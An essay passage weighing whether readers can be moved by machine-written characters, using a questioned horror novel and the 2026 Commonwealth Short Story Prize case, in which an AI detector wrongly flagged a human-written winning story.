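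We can't conclude from this that machine-written characters can win over readers who don't suspect a machine wrote them. The public doesn't know which passages came from a model, and Ballard may have invented the heroine, her captivity and her state of mind. Ratings also don't measure what readers liked, and a horror novel can keep people turning pages even if its heroine feels nothing except fear. Reviews from before the accusations would be better evidence if they discussed the heroine's feelings in passages of known origin.

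The year's most prominent prize case is weaker still, because the author may have written the story without AI. In May 2026, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". The regional judge, Sharma Taylor, called the story's language "sublime". Compact's *The AI Serpent in the Literary Grove* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, then ran the story through Pangram, which classified it as entirely machine-written.

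The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story online, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had been involved in writing it. *Granta*'s publisher, Rausing (2026), quotes Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also picked out a few passages as too oddly specific to fit the pattern of AI writing. Rausing warned that the verdict might reflect bias. Instead of using AI detectors, the prize's organisers interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. In June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the organisers were satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Nazir went on to win the overall prize.

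If the organisers are right, the judges admired a human story and the detector was wrong, so the case is not evidence about machine fiction. It still suggests how suspicion can affect a reading. A critic in Arts Lounge NYC's *Creativity Versus Technology* (2026), writing after the accusations, complained that the story's reflection felt "almost too deep to be natural". A commentator in New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), who also knew of the accusations, thought the story was not particularly good. The judges praised the story before the accusations, but their remarks quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) are about precision, atmosphere and voice, and don't mention the characters' feelings.
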